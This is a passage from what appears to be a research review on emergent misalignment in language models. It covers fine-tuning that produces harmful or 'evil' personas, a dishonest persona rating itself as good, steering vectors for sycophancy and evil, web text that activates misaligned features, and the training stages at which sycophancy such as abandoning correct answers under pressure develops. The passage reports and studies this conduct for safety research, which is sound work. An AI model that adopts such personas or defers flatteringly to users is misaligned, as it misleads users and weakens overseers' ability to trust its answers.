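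That doesn't rule out a malicious persona, because a dishonest character would also claim to be good. In a different self-assessment, these models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model. But the results are hard to reconcile with a single character that appears in the same form whatever the training data. They also weaken evidence from questionnaires, because a model's scores may not match what it does. This limits what can be concluded from *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), which reports that narrow fine-tuning changed models' scores for manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and empathy.

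Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and reject the persona account. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured how far 822 test questions were from the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation slightly overstates how well distance predicts harm, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best layer for each model.

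Changing only the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The datasets did not all change the model in the same internal direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction for bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one for risky financial advice, but −0.04 with the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

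Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a system prompt that told the model to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted harm after fine-tuning but, on average, not after the prompt. However, models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this comparison is not strong evidence against a persona.

A persona could also depend on context. Harmful examples might bring out a malicious character mainly in situations that resemble the examples, so the effect would still weaken with distance from them. If so, the word "persona" is still useful, but a persona would not be a fixed set of traits that a model either has or lacks.

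### Why would traits be linked?

At least three explanations are plausible. First, traits may occur together in human text. Characters who threaten people often lie to them too, and a network that predicts text well will learn this. Second, one internal feature may affect several behaviours, much as one gene can under the constraint hypothesis. Third, post-training may reward certain combinations, such as warmth with agreement, much as natural selection does under the adaptive hypothesis.

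These explanations can all be true at once, since training on human text could create a shared feature that post-training then strengthens. But they lead to different predictions about when a link between traits appears and what would remove it.

| Explanation | When the link should appear | What should break it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | During pretraining, following human patterns | Changing which traits occur together in the text |
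| Shared feature | Whenever training changes the feature | Blocking the feature while keeping the trained trait |
| Post-training rewards | After the stage that rewards the combination | Rewarding a different combination |

There is good evidence that models represent the relevant traits before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took steering vectors from early versions of a base model and added them to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, the assistant after preference training. A sycophancy vector from a version trained on 210 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, already raised the assistant's sycophancy by 16 points. An evil vector taken that early had no clear effect, but evil vectors taken later in pretraining did.

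Correlations between traits in people explain only some of the links between traits in models. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how strongly the 24 traits correlate in people, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the effects of fine-tuning. In one clear mismatch, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would predict.

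In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text behind the misaligned personas. They found features in four open-weight models that caused misalignment when steered, then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or manipulation. Other features responded to a style, such as sarcasm, across many subjects.

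Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. But Gemma 3 gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers, and few incoherent ones, after training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration. When the questions and answers came from random documents, 4.0% of answers were misaligned, so the content mattered as well as the format.

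This fits the idea that pretraining text supplies a character and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. It doesn't prove that the documents created the features, since a document can activate a feature without having shaped it. The models' pretraining data is also secret, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a public substitute. A direct test would be to pretrain two models, one without such documents, and give both the same harmful fine-tuning.

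Researchers can examine sycophancy at each stage of training separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training, which favours one answer over another. Many researchers had blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

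Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

However, one stage of training can move different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions, even if they are linked in the finished model. Between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's score for social sycophancy, such as validating users and avoiding direct advice, rose from 53% to 84%, while its tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure fell from 78% to 61%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

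Preference training can't yet be ruled out as a cause. Much of the text for supervised fine-tuning was written by other AI models that had already gone through preference training, so it may have had an indirect effect. The preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families.

Yang and colleagues' results show when sycophancy develops, but not when it becomes linked to other traits. To find that out, researchers could take a model from each stage of training, make it more deferential, and measure how its honesty and aggression change. If these traits already changed in the base model, rewards in post-training could not have created the link.

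Hunter and colleagues found similar cross-trait effects in three models, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, even though one model had no post-training. But all three learned from the same examples, which may explain the similarity. A better experiment would use several independently written sets of examples, including some that pair warmth with firm correction. If models learned that combination as easily as warmth with agreement, any link between warmth and deference would be weak. If models trained on those examples still became more deferential as they became warmer, a shared internal cause would be more likely.
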